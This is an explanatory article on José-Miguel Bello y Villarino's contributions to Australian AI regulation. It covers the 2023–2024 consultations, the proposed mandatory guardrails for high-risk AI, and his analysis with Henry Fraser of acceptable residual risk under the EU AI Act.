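# José-Miguel Bello y Villarino on Australian AI regulation

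## Who is José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, and what has Australia been deciding?

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is a legal scholar and Senior Research Fellow at the University of Sydney's law school. He studies how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and how public bodies use it. He is also an Associate Investigator at ADM+S, the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which the Australian Research Council funds. From 2025 to 2027 he holds an industry fellowship, in partnership with the New South Wales anti-corruption commission, on the governance of AI that public agencies use to fight corruption. According to his ADM+S profile, *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino*, he previously worked for the European Union and is on leave from Spain's diplomatic corps.

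Much of his contribution to Australian AI policy has come through ADM+S, which opened in mid-2020. The centre brings together nine universities and more than 80 researchers from the humanities, the social sciences and technology, according to *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023). It studies automated decision-making (ADM), which means using a computer system, with or without AI, to make a decision or a substantial part of one. A decades-old program that applies fixed rules to welfare claims therefore counts as ADM.

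### The problem: general law or duties in advance

When the federal government opened its consultation in 2023, Australia had no statute specifically about AI. But consumer protection, privacy, anti-discrimination and negligence law already applied to it, as did sector rules for things like medical devices and financial services. The government had to decide whether these laws were enough, or whether to impose duties that apply before any harm occurs, which lawyers call ex ante duties, as opposed to liability after the event. These duties would fall on developers (the organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (those that use them).

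The difficulty arises, for example, when a software company sells a program that reads CVs and scores applicants, and a retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. Such programs can be biased; Amazon abandoned one that favoured men over women. If the retailer's program marks a woman down because of her sex, she may have a discrimination claim, but she may never learn that software scored her. If she does find out, she must first take her complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which concentrates on mediating individual disputes, so she may reach a settlement while the retailer keeps using the program.

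Weatherall and colleagues found similar problems in the other fields. In negligence, a claimant may struggle to show that the developer of an underlying model owed her a duty, since they never dealt with each other. Individuals at the time had no direct right to sue under the Privacy Act. Consumer law relies heavily on giving people information, but it is unclear how a shopper can compare offers when software changes the advertisement and the price each time she looks.

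Existing law already imposes some preventive duties, however. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered a code in September 2023 that requires search engines to act against the most harmful AI-generated material. Medicines and medical devices have long had to meet safety requirements before they reach the market. These examples suggest that Australia can impose preventive duties without a new AI statute, but coverage is uneven, since a CV-scoring program falls under neither regime.

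### From discussion paper to proposals, 2023–2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which ran the consultation, released a discussion paper in June 2023. The department asked which AI risks existing law missed, whether Australia should ban some uses, and whether a risk-based approach was right. Under a risk-based approach, duties grow with the harm a system or use could cause. Software that decides who gets a job would carry many new duties, while software that plans parcel deliveries would carry few or none. The discussion paper sketched three levels of risk. ADM+S sent in its submission on 4 August 2023.

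The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, summarised the outcome: existing laws did not adequately address the risks, the government would regulate instead of relying solely on voluntary commitments, and it had yet to choose between amending current laws and taking another approach.

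The interim response cited the ADM+S submission. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, a notice on the centre's own website, reports that the government drew on the submission for a diagram of the life of an AI system, from design to use, with the harms that can arise at each stage. This is evidence that officials read the submission and found it useful, but it does not establish that they accepted its recommendations on the law.

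A temporary AI Expert Group then advised the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on binding rules. In September 2024 the government released the department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the most detailed document of the process. It proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for developers and deployers of high-risk AI, a way to decide which AI is high-risk, and three options for turning the guardrails into law. The public had four weeks to respond.

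### The ten guardrails

An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear internal roles and a plan for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that identifies and reduces risks;
3. protect its AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems before release, and monitor them afterwards;
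5. make meaningful human oversight and intervention possible;
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use or its outcome;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow third parties to check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the guardrails.

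At the same time, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with almost the same list. The text in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI* shows that only the tenth item differs. The voluntary version calls for organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, instead of requiring the conformity assessment as the mandatory version does.

The software company and the retailer would share the duties for the hiring tool. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted each duty to rest with whoever could best control the risk. The software company has the training data and can change the model, so it would test whether the scores disadvantage women or older applicants and explain the tool's limits to its customers. The retailer knows how its managers use the scores, so it would tell applicants about the software, handle their complaints and report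 serious failures to the software company.

Neither would have to remove every risk. The second guardrail called for measures to contain any residual risk, meaning risk that remained after steps to reduce it. The department also left open whether the developer, a third party or a government body would carry out the conformity assessment. The choice matters because a developer that certifies its own product faces much less scrutiny than one that must satisfy an outsider.

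### What would count as high-risk

The department proposed two routes into the high-risk category. One depends on use. An organisation would look at how it intended to use a system, or could foresee others using it, and consider the risk of adverse effects on:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, or something of similar weight;
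- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive those effects might be. In the department's examples, an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job is high-risk because it can affect access to work and discriminate against groups. A system that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data would probably not be high-risk. Automated rostering falls between the two, and could be high-risk if, for example, the software ignored an employee's caring duties.

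Unlike these principles, the EU AI Act, the European Union's risk-based law, lists high-risk uses. A list gives firms more certainty, but it can include harmless applications and needs updating. Principles adapt more easily, but they leave much of the judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system. The department suggested that the assessment of severity could take account of measures already in place to reduce the harm. A firm confident in its precautions might therefore conclude that its system is not high-risk, and so that it has no duty to have those precautions checked. The department asked for views on whether Australia should adopt a list instead.

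The other route covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. A test based on intended use works poorly for these models because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department was not entirely consistent about which models this route should cover. It first described the category as one for "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed applying the guardrails to all GPAI models. It also asked whether a technical measure, such as the amount of computation, would be a better way to decide which models to include.

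### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The guardrails would have needed legislation to have legal force, and the three options differ in where that force would come from. The department did not apply its hiring example to the options, but it described each in enough detail for a reader to do so.

Under the **domain-specific approach**, Parliament and regulators would add the guardrails to existing laws, one sector at a time. For the hiring tool, they could amend anti-discrimination or workplace law to require the retailer to check the software and inform applicants. The retailer would deal with a familiar regulator, and the rules could be tailored to hiring. But the software company might not be covered, because many current laws apply to those who use AI rather than those who build it. If the company sold a similar product to banks for scoring borrowers, a different agency might apply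 different definitions on a different timetable.

The **framework approach** would put the definitions and the guardrails into one new Act, which would have no effect until other laws referred to it. The framework Act might say that CV scoring is high-risk and set out the duties that follow. An amendment to workplace law would then have to make those duties binding, and the existing workplace regulator would enforce them with its existing powers and penalties. Banks and employers would work from the same definitions. But without the amendment, the retailer would have no new duties, and the regulator could not act against the software company wherever the older law did not apply to it.

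A **whole-of-economy approach** would mean a single AI Act covering all sectors. It would bind the software company and the retailer directly. The software company would have to complete its tests and conformity assessment before selling the tool, and an AI regulator (a new body, or an existing one with wider powers) could act against either firm without waiting for a change to workplace law. Discrimination law would still apply to the hiring decision. Where a sector already had equivalent rules, as with medical devices, the Act could let those rules apply instead.

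The department asked the public which option they preferred and did not formally choose one, but its analysis leaned toward a single Act. It expected the sector-by-sector route to produce "regulatory siloes" and the framework route to leave gaps, and it thought a single Act would give the most consistent coverage and enforcement. The drawbacks of an Act were mostly practical. It could duplicate existing obligations, regulators would have to coordinate, and creating or enlarging a regulator would take time and money. The department thought careful drafting could reduce the first two problems.

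The government later dropped these proposals. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied instead on existing laws and regulators, alongside an AI Safety Institute.

### How far the documents show his own views

Bello y Villarino is named on ADM+S submissions from 2023 and 2024, but they are weak evidence of his personal views on any given point. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at Sydney Law School, led the 2023 submission and consolidated the text. Bello y Villarino is one of its 27 contributing authors, and it doesn't attribute passages to individuals. Weatherall and colleagues also caution readers against assuming that every contributor agrees with every comment or recommendation. ADM+S (2024) repeated the caution in a May 2024 submission to a Senate committee. The policy library APO lists that submission among Bello y Villarino's works (APO, *Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino*).

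He is also a named author of the centre's response to the September 2024 proposals. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) favoured a single AI Act. The names are in alphabetical order, so his place near the front doesn't indicate how much he wrote. He put his name to that position, but a particular argument could be attributed to him only if he made it in a text he wrote alone.

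Some of Bello y Villarino's colleagues had helped to shape the proposals to which the centre was responding. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) names three of its members on the AI Expert Group: Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson. It does not list Bello y Villarino. ADM+S credited the group with leading the development of the proposal, whereas the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had developed the guardrails itself, in consultation with the group. On either account, the centre's support for the guardrails carries less weight as an outside endorsement than support from a body with no members in the group.

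His own commentary is a firmer guide, though there is less of it. His author page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, has two pieces on international AI governance. One presents a treaty signed by the United States and the European Union as a first step towards global regulation. The other, headlined "Good optics, less substance", is about the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

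## What did the submissions he contributed to recommend?

The submissions supported requiring organisations to reduce AI risks before harm occurs, provided that people also have a remedy when organisations fail to do so. In 2023, Bello y Villarino and his co-authors set out that condition and criticised the government's discussion paper in detail. In 2024, after the government published its guardrails, he and a partly different group of colleagues supported a single AI Act.

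### Why risk management needs consequences

Weatherall and colleagues gave the risk-based approach "qualified support" in August 2023. AI can cause harm faster and on a larger scale than earlier technology, so they favoured ex ante duties that begin at the design stage and continue with monitoring after release.

Their reservation was that a firm could identify a risk and do nothing about it. A regulator could penalise a firm for skipping its risk assessment, but they thought the harm itself must also be unlawful, with a credible threat of enforcement. Suppose a lender's software rejects people from poor suburbs who could repay a loan. Australian discrimination law does not generally cover socio-economic disadvantage, so the lender could note the problem in its risk assessment, leave the software unchanged and face no discrimination claim.

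Where the law does give people rights, they may struggle to use them. Australia has no federal human rights act, and the Australian Human Rights Commission cannot start a case on its own initiative. Mediated settlements set no precedent. If a system harms many people slightly, a regulator may dismiss each complaint as too small. Claims are also difficult to prove, because an AI system can pass its tests and then produce a single harmful output that nobody can reproduce. Weatherall and colleagues argued that because firms know this, they have less reason to prevent occasional or widely spread harms. They analysed where claims can fail in law but did not measure how often they do.

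### Enforcement, evidence and the supply chain

Weatherall and colleagues wanted regulators to keep a central role, with power to investigate without waiting for a complaint. They also wanted class actions, individual rights to sue, and wider standing (the legal right to bring a case) for competitors and advocacy groups. Federal environmental law already gives conservation groups standing in some cases. With a similar rule for AI, a union might challenge a biased hiring tool without first finding a rejected applicant willing to sue. Weatherall and colleagues expected lawsuits to remain difficult, expensive and rare, but thought even the possibility of being sued would change how firms behave.

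In a footnote they suggested a stronger remedy, that people who suffered harm could recover damages if an organisation had failed to assess or reduce a risk properly. Causation would be hard to prove, since a rejected applicant would have to show that proper testing would have prevented her loss. They thought the law would need at least to reverse the burden of proof or presume causation, and perhaps in some cases prevent the firm from rebutting that presumption.

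Claimants also need evidence. In *O'Brien*, a 2022 case in New South Wales, trade secrets were a key reason for refusing a man's request for information about an algorithm that had denied him social housing benefits. Weatherall and colleagues proposed keeping trade secret protection but using legislation or procurement contracts to make suppliers disclose essential information to regulators, independent experts or the public. They also suggested a public register of high-risk ADM systems, or at least those that government agencies use. The Australian Human Rights Commission raised a similar concern about evidence in *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), warning that opaque AI decisions about employment deny people access to redress.

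A software company may build its hiring tool on another firm's general-purpose model, which that firm trained on data from several suppliers. Weatherall and colleagues argued that responsibility cannot rest only with the last firm in this supply chain, especially if another is better placed to fix the problem. The retailer sees how a bias in the model affects applicants, but the model's developer may be the only firm able to correct it. They therefore called for a way to collect information about harm from everyone who uses a model and pass it to those able to act. They also asked whether Parliament should create specific duties for different firms in the chain, and whether product liability law should define "manufacturer" more broadly.

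### Why three risk levels would misfire

The 2023 discussion paper described low-risk systems as having minor impacts that were limited, reversible or brief. Medium-risk systems had high impacts that were ongoing and difficult to reverse. High-risk systems had very high impacts that were systemic, irreversible or perpetual.

Weatherall and colleagues tested these definitions on a hypothetical case in which software wrongly cuts off a person's income support, and the agency corrects the mistake two months later and pays what it owes. The interruption was brief and the agency reversed it, which points to low risk. But the person could not pay the rent in the meantime and lost their home, which the late payment does not restore. The definitions focus on whether the organisation can undo its decision, so they can miss lasting harm to the person.

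The definitions also assume that severe effects last a long time, so a severe but brief effect doesn't clearly fit any of them. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that Canada's four levels for automated government decisions might work better. But a fourth level alone would not solve the welfare problem, because an assessor would still need to consider the severity of the person's suffering separately from whether the agency can restore the payment.

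The department's 2024 proposals have a single high-risk category, which removes much of the difficulty. Under them, the software could be high-risk because of its effect on a person's legal position and health, no matter how quickly the agency corrected its errors.

Drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, Weatherall and colleagues raised the deeper problem that risk assessors tend to take the use of AI for granted and ask only how to make it less harmful. For public bodies, they suggested a balancing test like the one in freedom of information law. An official would record, for example, how much weight to give a privacy risk against an expected improvement in service. That record would also invite scrutiny of whether the improvement was real.

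### Data quality and human oversight

The discussion paper's list of safeguards did not mention data quality. Weatherall and colleagues considered this a gap, because poor or biased data can make a model unreliable and the Privacy Act's data quality rules apply only to personal information. A company could remove all identifying details from its old recruitment records, fall outside those rules, and still train a hiring tool that repeats past discrimination. The third proposed guardrail, on data quality and origin, later filled this gap.

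The paper listed a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees the system or takes the final decision. Weatherall and colleagues accepted that this can help, but objected to treating it as a safeguard in itself. For example, a spacecraft that must wait for human instruction before dodging debris may respond too late. They also cited research showing that people find automated tasks harder to monitor as the tasks become more complex.

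Human involvement can also obscure errors. For example, software might label someone a likely fraudster, and an official might then cut off their benefits. If the person can challenge only the official's decision, the score behind it may go unexamined. Outcomes reached without human involvement can escape review too. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that there is no reviewable decision without a human mental process. Weatherall and colleagues argued that this lets an authority disown an automated outcome by saying that nobody made a decision.

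Their most important example was Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. A Royal Commission traced the scandal to the policy of making recipients disprove their debts. An official applying that policy by hand would not have corrected the problem. Many critics blamed the lack of human decision-makers, which, according to Weatherall and colleagues, allowed politicians to present the scandal as a technical mistake. The fifth guardrail later called for "meaningful" oversight, but it leaves open the harder question of when a person can improve the result.

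### What the Senate submission added

The centre returned to liability in May 2024. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) asked whether product liability should cover software updates that introduce defects, since a product can be safe when a customer buys it and dangerous a year later. Because a particular AI error can be difficult to trace, they also suggested that an inquiry into fault could look at the firm's choices about design, documentation, risk management and marketing.

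They also borrowed an idea from aviation engineers, who recognise that a system can be unsafe even when it has no errors. For example, a hiring tool might produce accurate scores, but managers might mistake a rough estimate for a definitive judgement. Regulators would therefore need to look at how an organisation uses its software as well as the software itself.

He and his co-authors recommended looking at Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a first step towards regulation. It sets out procedures that government bodies must follow whether or not a system uses AI. They liked its simplicity, but noted that it does little to prohibit harmful outcomes directly.

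### One AI Act with updateable details

The department put forward three options in its 2024 guardrails consultation. Angus and colleagues backed the whole-of-economy option, an AI Act that would apply the guardrails to every sector.

Some heavily regulated sectors might be exempt from these duties, as in Europe. Government agencies could face stricter duties than private firms, with no phase-in period. Angus and colleagues based this on the government's promise to set an example in its use of AI. The welfare cases suggest another reason, which is that people who need income support cannot go to another provider.

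The details would sit outside the Act, in disallowable instruments. These are binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act and that either house of Parliament can strike down. If employers started using AI agents to conduct job interviews and the existing rules did not cover them, a minister could issue an instrument adding the practice to the high-risk category, without Parliament having to amend the Act. Sector regulators could add guidance on the likely risks and how to reduce them.

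Angus and colleagues wanted every part of the framework to be open to this kind of change, including the definition of high-risk AI, the content of the guardrails and which general-purpose models they cover. That would let the rules keep pace with the technology. It would also give ministers a great deal of power, because a later government could weaken the guardrails the same way unless either house of parliament objected.

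A central AI regulator or commission would supply expertise, apply the guardrails to government agencies and keep the system up to date. Angus and colleagues said this body might not be permanent. It could hand over to existing regulators once they had enough expertise. But its main task would be to keep the rules current, which will be necessary as long as AI keeps changing.

The support for an AI Act marks a shift from 2023, when Weatherall and colleagues warned against defining the scope of regulation by reference to AI. They preferred to target activities and outcomes, partly because AI-specific rules encourage firms to claim that their systems "aren't AI". Robodebt was again their main example, since it ran on basic, decades-old technology that such rules would have missed. An Act limited to high-risk AI would also miss such systems.

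The two positions are compatible if the Act is only one part of a larger reform. Angus and colleagues called the guardrails an important step that Australia could take now, though not a complete answer. The change may also reflect a different group of authors, since only six of the 13 in 2024, including Bello y Villarino, had contributed to the 2023 submission. It is therefore not good evidence that he changed his mind.

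### How the recommendations compare with other submissions

The government received more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Like the centre, several other bodies wanted economy-wide rules. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended a single AI Act. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) supported imposing mandatory duties in advance across the whole economy. The consumer group CHOICE wanted a standalone law with an AI Commissioner, plus reforms to consumer and privacy law. The think tank Per Capita also proposed a commissioner in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). These bodies speak mostly for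 consumers and researchers, who would not bear most of the compliance costs directly.

Industry was divided. AusPayNet, a payments body, generally supported the government's framework in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a single Act and preferred a narrow framework law. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) argues in detail for flexibility. For example, the AIIA thought that improvements in technology could soon make obsolete the EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, which is based on the amount of computation used in training.

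Updateable rules are a good answer to that complaint, because a minister could change the figure without a new Act. The AIIA itself suggested using delegated legislation, which includes disallowable instruments, to revise the list of high-risk uses. But its other objections were about how much to regulate. It wanted a system to count as high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm, a test that could exclude a hiring tool whose bias builds up over thousands of applications. It also opposed compulsory outside audits, because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards. Its members wanted certainty about their obligations, which frequent updates could reduce.

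**Burden of proof.** The AIIA also criticised European product liability reforms that let courts presume a defect or causation in technically complex cases. It feared more lawsuits and less innovation. Weatherall and colleagues had proposed a similar presumption in their 2023 footnote.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a middle course in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), under which whoever uses AI to make a decision would be liable by default. In the hiring case, the retailer would have to show that the software company was responsible, so the applicant would not have to work out which firm to sue. She would still have to prove that the software had caused her loss. The institute's co-director, Edward Santow, sat on the government's AI Expert Group.

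The Human Technology Institute also wanted people to be able to cite a breach of the guardrails in support of an existing legal claim. In its example, a bank relies on a credit-scoring tool that works well for large companies but poorly for small ones. A small firm already suing the bank for carelessness could point to the bank's failure to test the tool. The institute was wary of a separate right to sue over any breach, because people who had suffered no loss might sue. The 2023 footnote avoids this problem by requiring harm, but it would still need the presumption of causation that industry dislikes.

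**Whether to regulate in advance.** In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, rejected a single Act. It expected such an Act to create overlapping rules, and uncertainty until courts had interpreted it. It also thought existing law might be enough where harm is "reversible and compensable", although the stopped welfare payment shows how misleading "reversible" can be.

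The Productivity Commission was more convincing when it argued that regulators should compare AI with the realistic alternative, for example by judging a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than a world without accidents. That fits well with the balancing test that Weatherall and colleagues proposed for public bodies.

Updateable rules do not address the commission's main concern, that new law itself creates uncertainty. They also would not satisfy critics who reject preventive duties. The Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) likened the government's approach to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The comparison is weak because the guardrails would not ban high-risk AI, and carmakers already have to meet safety standards before they sell a car.

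Some supporters of regulation raised a more difficult objection. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the Australian policy group Good Ancestors backed meaningful duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But it argued that applying one set of guardrails to all models and organisations would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. A small shop that uses bought-in software to screen job applicants might struggle with the paperwork, while the same ten duties might be too light for a company whose model could help someone build a weapon. Brooks (2024), in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, likewise urged the government to tailor duties to specific AI systems.

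Angus and colleagues' proposals partly answer this objection. They allowed for different duties in different sectors, and a minister could use instruments to exclude less capable general-purpose models or change what the guardrails require. However, the objection is mainly about differences between models and between the organisations that build or use them, and these differences do not correspond to sectors. A power to write special rules for frontier developers also does not settle what those rules should require.

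Weatherall and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when they wrote that risk-based regulation could not simply be transferred to the largest models because even experts could not predict everything those models would do. They referred readers to the Gradient Institute on how to manage such models. The institute had told the same consultation that the government's approach ignored new risks to public safety from frontier models.

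## What does he take from European AI law, and what does he criticise?

Bello y Villarino and his co-authors take from European law the idea that organisations should manage AI risks in advance, but they doubt that Australia could simply copy the European system. Their most detailed criticism concerns how far a developer must reduce a risk before selling a system.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems on conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. Its developer must manage risks, check training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which in many cases the developer carries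 out itself.

For some other uses, firms have only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. The law adds no new duties for most remaining AI.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers must give technical information to firms that build on the models. The Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

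### Who decides that a system is high-risk?

Weatherall and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the Act uses risk in two ways. Lawmakers decide which uses are high-risk, and then each developer assesses and reduces the risks of its own system. They mainly criticised the lawmakers' list. Risk depends on the kind of harm, its severity and its likelihood, all of which can change. Software that awards students grades could do serious damage, while software that helps with another part of processing exam results might do very little. If a list covers both, the less harmful program carries the same heavy duties, which could deter small firms and cautious public agencies from using it.

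The Australian discussion paper seemed to prefer letting organisations assess their own systems. An organisation usually knows its system best, but it also saves money by choosing a lower category. A company selling hiring software might avoid months of testing by describing its scores as advisory, even if managers always follow them.

Weatherall and colleagues suggested two ways to limit this problem. The law could treat certain uses as high-risk by default and let an organisation justify a lower rating in a written assessment, kept for an audit or later dispute. It could also require a record of each system's category and the reasons for it, endorsed by a named person. Public agencies might have to publish these records in a register.

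Under the default rule, a tool that only checks whether applicants have attached a driving licence could leave the high-risk category. If the tool later turned out to reject qualified women, investigators could see what the company had claimed and who had approved the claim.

The final EU Act similarly lets a developer show that a system on the list does not pose a significant risk, but requires it to document its reasons. The legal scholar Martin Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gives as examples tools that find duplicate data or improve the wording of a text. The rule would also have been useful in Australia's 2024 proposals, which left much of this judgement to firms, but it only works if somebody checks the firms' reasons.

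### Why general-purpose models are harder

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left foundation models out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. By 2023 the two bodies that had to agree on the law were divided over these models. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to regulate them later, because the Act dealt with risks that people could assess from a system's purpose. The European Parliament wanted developers to test their models, examine the data for bias and help the firms that built on them. The final Act regulates the models, which is closer to the Parliament's position.

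Weatherall and colleagues explained why neither a list of uses nor a single assessment by the developer would be enough. The training data is too vast to check easily, and some risks appear only when someone uses the model for a particular task. A new version can also make an old use more dangerous. For example, hospital staff might use a model to summarise letters, then start relying on it for treatment advice after an upgrade, without knowing exactly what had changed. The developer would not know how the hospital used the model.

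They also worried that if only a few firms can afford to build the best models, those firms may decide who gets to study them. The submission therefore suggested that Australia might need to guarantee access for its researchers and teachers.

### What Australia would have to build

The EU Act relies on institutions that Australia mostly lacks. European standards organisations write technical standards, and private "notified bodies" certify products against EU rules. Weatherall and colleagues described the Act as effectively a product safety regime designed for the European single market. If Australia copied the Act's conformity assessments, it would also need people qualified to carry them out. Weatherall and colleagues doubted that such assessments could deal well with human rights even in Europe. European law also gives people more ways to seek a remedy when an assessment fails. The submission's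 main condition for supporting a risk-based approach was that people have such remedies.

They did think Australia could influence international rules. Its aviation safety regulator had set new risk benchmarks for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. Wing, a drone delivery firm owned by Google's parent company, met the benchmarks in trials in Canberra and Logan, which helped it expand into Europe and North America. Drones are a narrower subject than AI, but the case shows that a small market can matter if its regulator acts early. The submission recommended working on treaties and standards with countries such as Canada, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan.

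### How much risk reduction is enough?

Bello y Villarino's closest study of European AI law is *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino 2023), written with Henry Fraser, an ADM+S colleague at Queensland University of Technology. Because it has only two authors, it is better evidence of his views than the 2023 submission. The article examines the rule on residual risk, which the EU institutions were still negotiating at the time.

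The Commission's draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, taking account of the state of the art. Someone then had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because developers can always add another test or safeguard, and the draft set no point at which they could stop.

The AI draft took the phrase from EU rules on medical devices but left out their more sensible definition. Under those rules, a manufacturer does not have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, an electrosurgical unit would be safer at lower power, but below a certain level it would no longer work.

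The Commission also objected in 2010 to an international standard that let device manufacturers consider the cost of a safeguard, and later guidance for Europe ruled out economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certified devices reported that they no longer knew how far manufacturers should reduce risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. These responses show that the rule caused confusion and encouraged concealment, but not whether it made devices more or less safe.

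Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI developers to fall back on the "state of the art", which for medical devices had come to mean something like current good practice in the industry. Large technology companies could then set the standard for everyone. Google, for example, had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conceded that Google might previously have been too cautious, but they were troubled that it had changed its level of caution for purely commercial reasons.

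They preferred the Parliament's draft, which required that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". To explain what reasonableness involves, they turned to negligence law, where common-law courts consider:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe it would be;
- what precautions would cost;
- how far precautions would make the activity less useful.

Speed limits show why usefulness matters. A limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but remove most of the benefit of having cars. Australian courts already know this kind of reasoning because Australia is a common-law country.

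Reasonableness can also be the stricter test. If a system remains very dangerous after its developer has done everything possible, its benefits may be too small to justify using it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the test to favour caution, to guard against firms giving too much weight to their own costs. They suggested a standard from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a firm can usually refuse a safeguard only if the burden of adopting it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In some versions, the firm must be willing to spend more relative to the benefit as the danger increases. They thought this suited AI because some of its worst possible harms are unlikely but very serious.

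### The two tests applied to a hiring tool

These invented numbers illustrate the difference. A hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and its developer can add three safeguards, one after another. Each wrongful rejection counts as $10,000 of harm.

| Safeguard | Rejections prevented each year | Annual cost | Value of harm prevented | "As far as possible", read strictly | Reasonableness, using ALARP |
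|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Better training data | 800 | $100,000 | $8 million | Required | Required |
| A second model that checks rejections | 100 | $1.5 million | $1 million | Required | Probably required |
| A panel that rereads all rejected CVs | 10 | $4 million | $100,000 | Required | Not required |

A strict reading of "as far as possible" requires all three safeguards and then a search for a fourth. An ordinary cost–benefit test would require only the better training data, because the second model costs $1.5 million and prevents $1 million of harm. ALARP would probably still require the second model, since that cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. It would not require the panel, which costs 40 times as much as the harm it prevents. ALARP has no fixed ratio, however, so whether it requires the second model is debatable.

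In practice, the strict test could produce the weakest result. If most competitors used only better training data, the developer might call that the state of the art and stop there, leaving 200 wrongful rejections.

Under the reasonableness test, someone would still have to judge the tool as a whole. With the first two safeguards, it wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants a year. If human recruiters would have wrongly rejected 400 from the same pool, the tool is an improvement. If they would have rejected only 50, it may be unacceptable even though the developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

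### Why regulators and affected people should have a say

Much depends on who chose the $10,000 figure. If the developer valued each wrongful rejection at $1,000 instead, the second model would cost 15 times as much as the harm it prevented, and the developer would have a much better excuse for leaving it out. The total also doesn't show who the 100 rejected applicants are. If most are women over 50, they may reasonably object to an average that makes the tool look fair.

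Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised this as a strong objection to their approach. Even judges find it hard to compare such different interests, and a developer would have to do so before release, with its own money at stake. They argued that the phrase "as far as possible", which appears to avoid the problem, merely passes the choice to standards bodies. These bodies, run largely by people from the technology industry, have little experience of human rights.

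They therefore wanted regulators to issue guidance and affected people to help decide what risk is acceptable. Community groups often lack the money, status and technical knowledge to take part in writing standards, and some do not meet the entry requirements. As one remedy, they cited public funding for participants and for a central organisation to support them. They also suggested that a new EU AI Office could advise developers. Involving affected people would make the decision about acceptable risk more legitimate, but it leaves open what a regulator should do when job applicants and employers still disagree.

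### Which wording did the EU adopt?

The final law is a compromise. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, now requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, instead of "as far as possible". The new wording is close to the Parliament's. Developers need to identify only known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the article covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

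But the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the Parliament's word "reasonably" or its reference to involving experts and outside stakeholders. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other parts of the article allowed for reasonableness. Some of those parts survived, but the panel in the hiring example is technically feasible, and the article does not expressly make its cost a reason to leave it out.

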